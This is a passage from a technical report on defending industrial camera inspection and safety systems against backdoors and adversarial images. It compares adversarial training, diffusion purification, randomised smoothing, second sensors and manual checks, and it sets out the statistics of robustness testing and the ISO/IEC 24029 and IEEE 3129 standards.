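
### Finding and removing a backdoor

Many scans for backdoors try to reconstruct the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searches each pair of classes for a pattern that makes the model classify one as the other, and flags any pair whose pattern is a statistical outlier. At its chosen threshold, it missed an attack that changed every class and attacks whose trigger slightly warps the image. An anomaly detector has no pairs of classes to compare, so a scan would have to search for small patterns that lower the anomaly score.

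Guidance systems and people detectors mostly use object detectors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a way to scan these models for backdoors without needing their weights. The scan examines the candidate boxes that a model produces before it discards the duplicates, but a sealed commercial product may not expose those boxes. The paper also expects the supplier to document the make-up of the training set.

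Published success rates for such tools are probably too optimistic. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the 183 defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the same digits and small photographs that BadSAD used. Few papers tested clean-label attacks, and almost none tested the defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. When Abad and colleagues reran selected defences on harder images and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

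Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Zhang and colleagues retrained their sorting model with extra clean demonstrations, and the trigger still worked in three or four of five attempts. When they used a filter that found the trigger object and erased it from the image, one attack in five succeeded. Running the filter on a small computer of the kind a robot might carry reduced output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes. But the filter checks only the background, so an attacker could evade it by putting the trigger on the workpiece.

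A plant can avoid repairing a poisoned model by keeping each version of the training set, the model and the threshold, and rolling back to the versions from before the attack. With a memory bank, it may be enough to delete the poisoned features, which restores the crack's distance to 5.0. With a neural network, the plant has to restore a clean earlier copy or train it again. In both cases somebody has to work out when the poisoning began, and after months of automatic retraining the last clean version may no longer suit the current lamp or product.

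The plant also has to find the bad parts it has already shipped. Poisoning leaves better evidence for this than an altered or replayed image does, because the archived pictures are genuine. The plant can run them through a clean model to find the cracks that the poisoned one missed.

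## Which defences hold, and what do they cost?

A model trained on clean data is still open to evasion, because ordinary images don't prepare it for images altered on purpose. The most direct remedy is adversarial training, in which software alters images to fool the model throughout its training and the model learns from the altered images.

### Training on attacked images

Researchers write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

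minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ₘ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, m; θ) ]

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, x is a training image, m is the correct answer for it, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is an evasion attack: PGD, often with about ten steps, looks for the permitted change that makes the loss ℓ as large as possible. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked image. Training repeats both steps for every batch of images.

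In the weighted-sum detector from earlier, the absolute weights added up to 100, so changing each pixel by two brightness levels could hide a defect. Adversarial training tends to reduce this sum. If it fell to 40, the same attack would lower the defect's score only from 0.90 to 0.59, still above the threshold of 0.50. But the model would also make less use of faint clues spread over many pixels, which are the only sign of some real defects. This is one reason accuracy on clean images tends to drop.

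Adding random noise to the training images takes much less computation, but it doesn't work. Cao and colleagues trained two detectors this way and attacked them on four products from MVTec AD with a budget of 2/255. The detectors' average AUROCs were 2.7% and about 0.5%.

### Why the training needs artificial defects

An anomaly detector's training set has no defective images, so the inner attack in adversarial training can only alter normal images to cause false rejects. In the extreme case, the model could satisfy the training objective by giving every image a low anomaly score.

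The usual solution is to use software to add damage to pictures of good parts and treat the results as defects. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* measured the effect on a detector called COBRA. Adding these artificial defects raised COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD from 57.6% to 89.1% on clean images and from 10.8% to 75.1% under attack.

COBRA makes a defect by applying at least two severe distortions to an image of a good part, such as blurring the image, warping it or pasting a piece of it elsewhere in it. A separate model then checks whether the part still looks normal. If it does, the software distorts the image again.

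The "spurious negative pairs" come from contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar descriptions to two versions of the same image and different descriptions to any other pair. This pushes apart the descriptions of two different good parts, which should be close together. That narrows the gap between good and defective parts and points the attacks used in training in unhelpful directions. COBRA therefore adds a training term that pushes each good image away from a damaged copy of itself. The detector scored 76.4% on clean images and 58.7% under attack with ordinary contrastive training, and 83.7% and 68.2% with the new term. Adding a simple good-or-bad classifier on top accounted for the rest of the improvement.

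*PatchGuard* describes a detector of the same name that takes more care over where the damage goes. Heat maps from a standard network first locate the object, so that the software doesn't scratch the empty background. The software then distorts a tilted rectangle whose sides measure 5% to 30% of the image's width and height. Since it chose the rectangle, it knows which areas are defective and can train the detector to mark them. PatchGuard divides each image into 256 squares, scores each one, and takes the mean of the five highest as the image's score. (The "patches" in its name are these squares. It is not a defence against printed adversarial patches.)

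PatchGuard uses a vision transformer, which describes each square of the image by mixing in information from the others. An extra term in the loss spreads this mixing over more squares, so the result depends less on any small group of them. The table shows what each choice contributed on MVTec AD. The training attack used ten PGD steps and the test attack used 1,000, both with a budget of 8/255.

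| Version | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Without adversarial training | 94.7% | 12.9% |
| Without the term that spreads the mixing | 89.3% | 60.7% |
| With simpler artificial defects (CutPaste) | 79.1% | 60.3% |
| With an older type of network (ResNet-50) | 88.1% | 27.6% |
| PatchCore with an adversarially trained network | 92.3% | 14.3% |

Adversarial training helped by far the most, though it lowered clean AUROC by 6.6 points, and it helped little when added to existing detectors. PatchCore stayed nearly defenceless even with features from a robust network, and adding attacked images of good parts to its memory bank did not help. GLASS, which does train on artificial defects, reached only 26.7%.

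The evidence for the mixing term is the ten-point gain in the table. The paper's mathematical argument is weaker because it gives an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, whereas proving robustness requires a lower limit.

The AUROC figures under attack are probably too high. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the worst possible attack can't improve a detector's AUROC. But *PatchGuard*'s supplement gives 71.8% for clean capsule images and 79.6% for attacked ones, and COBRA's carpet result rises from 60.7% to 84.9% under attack. In those categories, at least, the attack was far from the worst case. The supplement describes attacks that change a sum over all the squares, but the image's score depends on the five highest-scoring squares, so attacking those five might do more damage.

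### Purification removes the defect too

Purification tries to clean the image before the detector receives it. DiffPure, a method from 2022, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures. It first adds noise to the incoming image x:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The noise masks the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model then rebuilds a clean image.

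Cleaning images this way suits the recognition of cats or bolts, since a bolt is still a bolt afterwards. But a crack, like an attacker's changes, is a small departure from the pictures the diffusion model learned from, so the model removes it from the image too. Cao and colleagues put DiffPure in front of CFA, one of the detectors whose scores PGD had reduced to 0. The table gives averages over all 15 products in MVTec AD, with an attack budget of 2/255.

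| Noise steps (of 1,000) | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 300 | 63.0% | 49.6% |

No noise level makes purification useful for inspection, because a little noise leaves the attack intact and a lot removes the defect as well. On toothbrushes, purifying with 300 steps lowered the AUROC on unattacked images to 36.4%, which means that defective brushes usually looked more normal than good ones after purification.

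Cao and colleagues' own detector, AdvRAD, also adds noise and rebuilds the image, but then compares the result with the input. Rebuilding removes both the crack and the attack, so the two images differ visibly at the crack, and AdvRAD uses that difference as the anomaly score. The attack adds little to the score because a change of two brightness levels is tiny next to a crack. AdvRAD reached 93.9% on clean MVTec AD images and 81.1% under attack.

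Stronger attacks reduced these results. AdvRAD's noise is random, so an attacker who knows the design can average the gradient over many draws, as EOT does for printed patches. On VisA, this lowered the AUROC under attack from 81.3% to 73.9%. Another test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack methods, in a version adapted to random defences. On four MVTec AD products, AdvRAD averaged about 97% under ordinary PGD but 75.6% under this version of AutoAttack, with 65.8% for toothbrushes.

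COBRA and PatchGuard, both from 2025, returned to adversarial training. Neither paper's main comparison on MVTec AD includes AdvRAD, so it isn't clear whether either method improves on it.

| Detector | Budget | Clean | Attacked | Worst product under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD | 2/255 | 93.9% | 81.1% | Cable, 38.9% |
| COBRA | 2/255 | 89.1% | 75.1% | Screw, 36.4% |
| PatchGuard | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% | Carpet, 43.2% |

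AdvRAD did better than COBRA at the same budget, though COBRA's test attack may have been stronger, since it ran 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points. PatchGuard was tested at four times that budget, so it can't be ranked against the other two on these numbers. The last column matters more to a factory than the averages, because a production line usually makes one kind of product. Each detector did worse than chance on at least one product, and PatchGuard's AUROC for screws was 55.4% before any attack.

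### Filters and a baby's soother

Simpler filters work on the same principle as purification. Feature squeezing rounds pixel values to fewer brightness levels, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the picture from a sample of its pixels and keeps it as smooth as possible.

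*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of all four on a real product. The work was part of STAR, an EU-funded project on AI in manufacturing. Philips in the Netherlands and the car-parts maker Iber-Oleff in Portugal supplied inspection tasks, but the reported accuracies appear to cover only Philips's soothers. The model sorted pictures of the soother's upper part into good and defective, and a missed defect there could harm a baby.

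The classifier was 93% to 98% accurate before any attack. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool each reduced its accuracy to below 30%, while NewtonFool reduced it only to 84%. Three of the filters restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, but total variation minimisation failed. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, so its images land just across the decision boundary, and a little rounding or blurring is probably enough to move them back. FGSM and PGD use the full perturbation allowed and move images further past the boundary.

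Rožanec and colleagues write that "all the defenses failed" against FGSM and PGD, but they also name adversarial training as the best of the five defences they tried. By "all" they probably mean the four filters, which would make the two statements consistent. They report no accuracy for the adversarially trained classifier under PGD, so the soother tests are better evidence against filters than for adversarial training.

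The soother classifier's training data included labelled pictures of real defects, so adversarial training could use attacked versions of those pictures instead of artificial defects. A plant with enough labelled pictures of bad parts might therefore do better with an adversarially trained classifier than with a robust anomaly detector, at least for known kinds of defect.

### A guarantee, and how little it covers

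All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. Randomised smoothing gives certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size alters the system's prediction for a given image. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

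Suppose a share p of the noisy copies of a cracked part get the verdict "defective". An attacker then adds a change of length r, measured as L2 distance. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. The noise spreads equally in every direction, so the attack only moves the centre of the cloud of copies by r along one line. Write z for the position of a copy along that line before the attack.
2. For a given p, the model most vulnerable to this shift gives the verdict "defective" to the copies furthest back along the line, since the attack moves copies away from there. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics.) It says "defective" when z is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Φ(a) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.
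3. After the attack each copy sits at z + r, so the share of "defective" verdicts drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. This share stays above one half as long as the number in the outer brackets is positive.

The verdict therefore can't change while

r < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 0.58. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image has 196,608 values. If the attacker spreads a change of length 0.58 evenly over them, each value changes by 0.58/√196,608, or 0.0013, which is about a third of one brightness level.

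The PGD attack that can change each value by up to two levels produces a perturbation with a length of up to 3.5, six times the radius. Covering it at the same p would require a σ of about 1.5. Since the whole range from black to white is 1, noise that strong would hide the part completely. A printed patch is even further outside the radius because it changes thousands of values by large amounts.

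Cao and colleagues applied smoothing to AdvRAD and found that the noise hides some defects long before that point. For bottles, σ = 0.125 gave an AUROC of 99.9%, with 92.0% certified against changes of length 0.1 but 0% at length 0.2. Doubling the noise reduced the AUROC to 66.5% even without an attack. Results for grids were much better, with 98.2% certified at length 0.2 under the stronger noise.

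These figures may not be strict guarantees, because Cao and colleagues state their theorem for the average score, but it holds only for the majority vote. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, nine copies in ten score 0.51, and the tenth scores 0. The majority vote is "defective", but the average score is 0.46, which is a pass.

The vote is also slow. To be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.99, a system needs about 690 noisy copies, even if they all get the same verdict. At AdvRAD's half a second per image on an old graphics card, that takes almost six minutes per part. Modern hardware would be much faster, but a line that inspects a part every ten seconds would still need a lot of it to certify every image.

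### Alarms for altered images

A plant can try to detect tampered images without changing the model. The filters from the STAR tests can be used for this. The system scores each image before and after filtering and flags it if the scores differ greatly. This should catch DeepFool images, since three of the filters undid that attack's effect. It would probably miss many PGD images, because the classifier still got them wrong after filtering, so the two results would agree.

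False alarms are the larger practical problem. A line that inspects a part every ten seconds handles 8,640 parts a day. The transparency check described earlier missed 4.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless images. An alarm with those error rates would go off about 276 times on a day without any attack. If an attacker altered ten images, it would catch nine or ten of them, but only about one alarm in 30 would be real. Staff who open hundreds of harmless images every day will soon stop looking carefully. It is more useful for a plant to track how often the alarm goes off, since a sudden rise for parts from one supplier is informative even when single alarms are not.

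Cryptographic authentication of the camera's frames causes almost no false alarms, but it can't detect a change made in front of the lens.

### Checks outside the model

**A second sensor** helps when the attack on the first one doesn't affect it. A laser scanner that measures height can find a crack that an altered camera image no longer shows. Suppose the camera system misses 2% of defects, the scanner misses 10%, their errors are independent, and the line rejects a part if either system flags it. Without an attack, 0.2% of defects get through. If an attack makes the camera system miss every defect, the figure rises to 10%, compared with 100% without the scanner. A second sensor also increases false rejects. If each system wrongly rejects 3% of good parts, together they reject almost 6%.

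A second camera gives less protection than these numbers suggest. If both models build on the same public network, an attack on one may also work on the other. An intruder who can replace one video stream can often replace both. The scanner also misses some defects, such as stains that don't change the surface height.

Sending a **reference part**, such as the cracked test casting described earlier, through the line every 200 parts takes up half a percent of the line's capacity. At ten seconds per part, this exposes a raised threshold or a permanently replaced image within about 33 minutes. It doesn't reveal an attack that affects only selected parts, such as a patch that a supplier has put on its own bad castings.

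**Random manual checks** can find those parts, because an attacker doesn't know which ones a person will pick up. If inspectors examine a share q of the parts that passed and recognise a defect with probability c, the chance that they find at least one of n bad parts is:

P = 1 − (1 − q·c)ⁿ

With q = 1% and c = 75%, a single bad part has a less than 1% chance of being found. The chance of finding at least one is 53% for 100 bad parts and 95% for 400. Manual checks are therefore good at exposing a supplier who passes off bad parts month after month, but they will rarely stop someone who needs to get only one through. Inspectors have to look at the part itself, not its camera image, because a replayed image would show a sound part.

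Human inspection is also inconsistent. Rožanec and colleagues report that workers who labelled inspection images became less accurate over time, which they attribute to fatigue, and that inspectors disagree with one another. They suggest mixing in artificial images with known answers to measure how attentive inspectors remain. They also cite research showing that people tend to shift responsibility for decisions onto machines. It therefore seems wise to have inspectors judge each part before they see the model's result.

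Rožanec and colleagues propose an inspection system that sends a part to a person when the model is uncertain. This approach has the same weakness as the entropy check described earlier, so some parts have to be picked at random for manual inspection.

**Safe stops** matter most where a camera watches for people. The controller can treat a missing, late or inconsistent image as if somebody were standing there. It can also stop the machine on a single detection and restart it only after a long run of clear frames, which helps against a patch that fails whenever the wearer turns. The drawback is that the machine stops needlessly when the model reports a person who isn't there. If that happens in one frame out of 10,000, a camera that takes 20 frames a second would stop the machine about 173 times a day. Requiring two detections in a row would sharply reduce these false stops, but would also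 give the patch a better chance of hiding its wearer.

An attacker who wants to halt production can also do so easily by triggering a stop. Limits on speed and force, like those on the robot arm that closed on a hand, don't have this drawback.

### What a plant pays

| Measure | Accuracy on clean images | Time | False rejects or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 6.6 points of AUROC lost in PatchGuard | Training takes roughly 11 times the computation; inspection is no slower | Many more if missed defects stay fixed |
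| AdvRAD | 93.9% AUROC, against 99.2% for CFA | 0.5 seconds per image; 46 seconds with every rebuilding step | More than with CFA, probably |
| Randomised smoothing | From no loss to a third of the AUROC, depending on product and noise | Hundreds of model runs per part | Severe where the noise hides defects |
| Second sensor | Fewer missed defects | Little, if it works in parallel | Adds its own |
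| Reference parts | No effect | 0.5% of capacity at one in 200 | None, if the line removes them reliably |
| Random manual checks | Finds some missed defects | Staff time, away from the line | Only the inspectors' own mistakes |

AdvRAD can avoid the 46 seconds by rebuilding the picture in one step. On toothbrushes, this was as accurate as using all the steps, and on screws and wood it was more accurate.

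The 6.6 points that adversarial training costs sound modest, but they translate into a lot of scrap. Assume that the scores of good and bad parts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the plant sets its threshold to miss 2% of defects, the share of good parts that pass is:

pass rate = Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.05 )

Without adversarial training, PatchGuard has an AUROC of 94.7%, which the formula converts to a pass rate of about 59% for good parts. With adversarial training, the AUROC falls to 88.1% and the pass rate to 35%, so the plant would reject another quarter of its good parts to resist an attack that may never happen. Real lines may do worse than the formula predicts. On VAD, PatchCore passed only 16.5% of good parts with almost the same AUROC.

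Few manufacturers would accept this to protect against an intruder who can alter images but can't directly change the pass/fail result. It might be cheaper to run both models and let only the accurate one reject parts. Parts on which the two disagree would be first in line for manual checks. An attacker would then have to fool both models to avoid extra scrutiny, and the robust model's false alarms would take up staff time instead of causing good parts to be rejected.

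## What can robustness testing prove?

A manufacturer that pays for one of these defences will want evidence that it works. Three kinds of test can provide it, and they differ in how the tester chooses the images. A statistical test samples images like those the system will meet in use and counts the errors. An attack-based test searches around each image for a change that causes an error. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every image in a defined set at once, such as all images within a given perturbation budget of one photograph.

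| Test | What a pass establishes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The error rate on images of the same kind is probably below a limit | New conditions, or an attacker who chooses the image |
| Attack-based | This attack, with these settings, failed on these images | A better attack |
| Formal verification | No image in the defined set causes an error | Changes outside the set, or faults elsewhere in the system |

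### How many images a claim needs

Suppose a detector misses a share p of cracked castings, and a tester runs n of them through it. If the castings are independent of each other and typical of production, the chance that the detector catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

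p ≈ 3/n

A test of 3,000 castings with no misses supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million castings with no misses. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of castings tested, and two misses raise it to about 6.3/n. For 3,000 castings, these bounds are 0.16% and 0.21%.

Only cracked castings count towards n here. If 2% of castings are cracked and the line inspects one casting every ten seconds, 3,000 cracked castings take about 17 days to arrive, and three million take about 47 years. Testing for false rejects is much faster, since 3,000 good castings pass the camera in under nine hours.

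A hundred photographs each of 30 castings make 3,000 images, but photographs of the same casting are not independent, so they may hold little more information than 30 castings. In that case, a test with no misses would only put the upper bound on the miss rate at 3/30, or 10%. Repeated testing also weakens the claim. A model that misses 0.1% of cracks has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-casting test by luck. If a team tries 20 such models, each on fresh castings, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

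### An attacker doesn't draw at random

The 3/n bound is an upper limit on the error rate for images drawn in the same way as the test images. If one image in a million causes the model to miss a crack, this will happen about once per million parts in ordinary production. An attacker who can find and reproduce that image can cause the error every time.

The weighted-sum detector from earlier shows how large the difference between random noise and an attack can be. To hide the defect, random noise of two brightness levels would have to shift the score by about 50 times the typical amount, and the chance of that is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. A tester could add such noise to three million images of the defect without seeing a miss, yet FGSM hides the defect in one step with the same budget.

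The bound can still be useful in an attack-based test. If PGD with fixed settings fails on all 3,000 randomly chosen cracked castings, it probably works on no more than 0.1% of such castings. A different attack, or the same one with more steps, needs its own test. A supplier who can choose which cracked casting to send might also look for one in that 0.1%.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

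A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled, because it produces an image that fools it. If the attack fails, there may be no such image within the perturbation budget, or the search may have missed it.

Searches often miss adversarial images because of gradient masking, in which something in the system hides the gradient that the attack follows. Suppose a plant makes the weighted-sum detector round its score to one decimal place. A tiny change to a pixel now leaves the score at exactly 0.9, so the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the image, and its success rate drops to zero. The detector is as weak as before, because an attacker who ignores the rounding and computes the gradient of the original score can still bring that score down to 0.12, which the system rounds to 0.1 and passes.

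That is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Averaging AdvRAD's gradient over many random draws was another adaptive attack. If the plant has an alarm for altered images, an adaptive attacker looks for an image that gets past both the alarm and the detector.

Published defences have a poor record against such attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several cases. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference, and Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack in 2020. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original tests had, often by more than ten percentage points. A later method was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack is a fixed collection of attacks, so passing it doesn't replace testing with an attack built for the particular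 defence.

One of Talluri's cases, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues, is relevant to inspection. It found that purification with diffusion models fails once the attack computes its gradients correctly and samples enough of the defence's randomness, even if the system takes a majority vote. The result may not apply to AdvRAD, which compares the rebuilt image with the input instead of classifying the rebuilt image. But AdvRAD also uses a diffusion model, so its scores under attack should be checked in a similar way before a plant relies on them.

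Testers can look for signs that an attack isn't working properly. More steps or a larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and an attack with a budget large enough to replace the whole picture should always succeed. An attack is also suspect if it has full access to the model but does worse than one without that access, or if it raises a detector's AUROC, as happened in some of the COBRA and PatchGuard tests.

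Building a good adaptive attack requires access to the system's design, so a plant that buys a sealed inspection camera can't do it without the supplier's help. The plant can still run query attacks and stick printed patches on parts.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

Formal verification can prove that a property holds, find a counterexample, or end without an answer. The earlier calculation for the weighted-sum detector is exact, so it proves that a change of one brightness level can't hide the defect when the threshold is 0.50, because the defect's score can't fall below 0.508. The image that scores 0.12 after a two-level change is a counterexample to the same claim for two-level changes.

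Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as neural networks grow, so many verifiers track a range that is certain to contain each internal number. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two units in the network both copy it, and the output is the first copy minus the second. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only separate ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2, because it doesn't record that the two copies are equal. It therefore can't prove that the output is below 1. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, so in a deep network the verifier may be unable to prove that a safe image is safe.

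Verifiers are also programs with bugs of their own. Talluri cites a test set called SoundnessBench that exposed errors in three established ones.

A proof covers only one photograph, but a plant can use random sampling to estimate how many other castings are open to attack. If a verifier proves robustness for each of 3,000 randomly chosen cracked castings, then with 95% confidence at most 0.1% of such castings are open to any attack within the budget. This is the strongest claim against evasion in this section, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, it assumes that the attacker can't choose the casting, and it covers only the small pixel changes in the budget. The certified radius from randomised smoothing could replace the proof, with the loss of accuracy described earlier.

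### Evening light and other ordinary changes

Tests of natural variation belong with the statistical tests, even when their results look as bad as those of an attack. *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) presents the RobustAD benchmark, built because earlier benchmarks relied on changes made by software. It has about 4,400 images of metal parts, piles of packets and circuit boards. Models train under one set of conditions and are tested under others, such as different light, a different background or a shifted part. The table gives the AUROC of two anomaly detectors, PatchCore and PADIM, on circuit boards.

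| Condition | PatchCore | PADIM |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Lighting at other times of day | 73.9% | 10.4% |
| The same, with automatic white balance | 81.6% | 7.0% |
| Board slightly rotated | 68.5% | 31.8% |
| Board shifted | 67.2% | 40.9% |
| Shadows | 46.7% | 60.7% |

PADIM ranked the boards perfectly under the training conditions and in almost exactly the reverse order when the camera corrected its colours automatically. PGD degraded other detectors similarly with changes of two brightness levels. Unlike PGD's changes, the evening light was not optimised to fool a detector, and it changes many pixels by far more than two levels.

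Tests against attacks and tests under natural variation therefore can't replace each other. A detector proven robust to every perturbation within a budget of 2/255 might still fail in evening light, and one that works all day might fail against PGD. Test results under natural variation are also easier to turn into a forecast, because a plant can measure how often each condition occurs and weight the results accordingly, whereas attacks have no such frequency.

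Changes made by software seem to be a poor substitute for real ones. Pemula and colleagues also tested PatchCore on a version of MVTec AD with artificial noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes. PatchCore's area under the precision-recall curve, another measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, fell by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 26.9 points on the circuit boards. The products also differ, so the artificial changes don't account for all of the gap.

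Pemula and colleagues summarise each model with a measure called Average Relative Drop. In their results it works as an average fall in percentage points, with any improvement counted as zero. For PatchCore on metal parts the average is 4.1 points, but the fall on one of the backgrounds is 13 points, which is the more relevant figure for a factory with that background.

The results also depend on details that a test report could easily leave out. GNL, a detector that adapts to new conditions during use, scored 11.8% on the boards photographed with automatic white balance when the images were 256 pixels a side, and 83.1% at 512. The sample sizes are also modest. The lighting test has 90 faulty boards, so by the 3/n rule, even a perfect result at a chosen threshold would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 3%.

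Some engineers would test natural variation and skip the attacks. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting template for models that work on industrial sensor readings. They prefer realistic stress tests because adversarial perturbations rarely occur in practice, and they consider formal guarantees a poor fit for most industrial uses. This reasoning is sound for accidents but fails for security because an attacker looks for the rare case, which is also why the random noise test fails. Their advice to plot performance against the severity of a disturbance would also work for cameras. For example, a plant could dim the lamp in steps to find the level at which the detector starts to miss cracks.

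### A shortcut to one failure in a billion seconds

Safety engineers often work with failure rates far lower than a test set can verify. A 2023 survey of attacks and defences for vision models gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per second where lives are at risk, citing the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. At one image every ten seconds, that is one error in 100 million images. The 3/n rule would then require a test of about 300 million images without an error, which is not feasible to repeat after every software change.

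The survey proposes to attack a small number of images instead. Its test runs as follows:

1. Attack about 100 images with several methods, and repeat over a range of settings for both the attacks and the model's defences.
2. Divide the number of wrong classifications by the computing time the model needs to classify the images.
3. Treat this figure as an upper limit on the failure rate in difficult but ordinary conditions, and reject any model that doesn't consistently meet the safety standard.

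The argument behind step 3 is that dust, lens flare and failing sensors can by chance produce the kind of change an attacker would choose, but not a worse one. In the survey's experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, every combination of model and defence failed by many orders of magnitude. Under attack, the models made roughly one error every ten seconds on the digits and 100 a second on the photographs.

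This works for rejecting models, because 100 images are enough to show that a model fails most of the time, but it can't show that a model is good enough. If all the attacks failed on 100 images, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate under those attacks, which is far above one in 100 million. The survey says its attacks aren't the strongest possible and may underestimate the failure rate, so its figure can't serve as an upper limit. RobustAD's results are a second problem for step 3, because ordinary lighting changes can far exceed an attacker's pixel budget.

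Dividing by computing time also causes trouble. Suppose a model classifies 100 attacked images in one second and gets 20 wrong, a rate of 20 failures per second. A defence that makes the model ten times slower without preventing any of the errors cuts the rate to two per second, so the model looks ten times safer. The survey found that the modest improvements it reported came largely from the extra time, not from better accuracy. For a factory, the number of parts inspected per hour would be a better basis.

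The survey also takes the standards to mean that each component must meet the target on its own, so a second sensor or an alarm would not count. That seems too strict, because safety engineers routinely rely on redundancy. The idea of running a quick attack test after every software change is still useful. The test can show that a new version is worse than the last one, if both are tested on the same computer with the same attacks.

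### What the ISO/IEC and IEEE documents ask for

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), still in its first edition, is a full standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods.

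Under Part 2, the tester defines a domain of inputs and then a criterion for one of the four properties ISO/IEC lists: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. For a model that inspects castings, stability could mean that the verdict "cracked" stays the same throughout the domain, and sensitivity could mean that the anomaly score changes by no more than 0.05. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the result, for example whether the crack or the conveyor belt behind it determines the score. Reachability applies to a system that acts in a loop, such as a camera-guided arm that must never enter a certain space. The method is meant to complement statistical tests.

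Part 3 covers the statistical tests and is not yet a published standard. ISO/IEC (2025) dated the draft 8 December 2025, voting by ISO/IEC members closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC lists a final draft registered for formal approval. The final wording may differ from the December text, which contains a fair number of "shall" requirements. A tester has to:

- define the intended domain of use and say whether the test concerns unusual conditions inside it or conditions outside it;
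- set and justify thresholds before the assessment;
- test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations;
- collect representative data regularly after deployment and test against the same thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk.

The draft's examples include noise, changes in light and weather, and adversarial examples, which it classes as a matter of robustness within the intended domain. It also includes several ways to measure robustness, the simplest of which are to compare performance with and without a disturbance or to calculate the share of tests that fail.

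Simulation can also estimate the probability of rare failures. One method works in stages, first finding the tenth of random disturbances that bring the score closest to the threshold, then generating new disturbances around those, and repeating. Six stages of one in ten reach a probability of one in a million. At 1,000 simulations a stage, this takes about 6,000 runs instead of three million. The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated disturbances are, and like the 3/n rule, it covers random failures, not those an attacker causes deliberately.

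The draft sets no numerical threshold for robustness. The organisation chooses one to suit the task and the risk, and the system counts as robust if the measured drop or failure rate is lower. This rule makes no allowance for sampling error. A detector that catches all ten cracked castings in a test has a measured miss rate of zero, so it would pass at any threshold above zero, but ten castings can't rule out a true miss rate of 26%. The draft does require data that cover the domain as fully as possible, which should prevent the worst abuses, but a plant would do better to compare its threshold with the upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

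The draft also suggests treating low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. This would mislead a plant that used it to judge resistance to attacks, because a strong attack can also make a model confidently wrong.

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for "image recognition services", IEEE 3129, which IEEE (2023) lists as active since June 2023. It provides test specifications and indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks, and a framework for assessing a service under various settings. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as specifying robustness requirements, but IEEE's own summary doesn't mention requirements, and neither description gives a minimum score. The standard seems best suited to sorting fasteners or recognising labels. An anomaly detector that outputs a score would need a threshold before indicators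 for recognition made sense.

| Document | Status | Changes covered | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | Overview only | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard, 2023 | Those the tester defines mathematically | The tester's own criterion |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Final draft | Natural disturbances, new conditions, adversarial examples | The organisation's own threshold |
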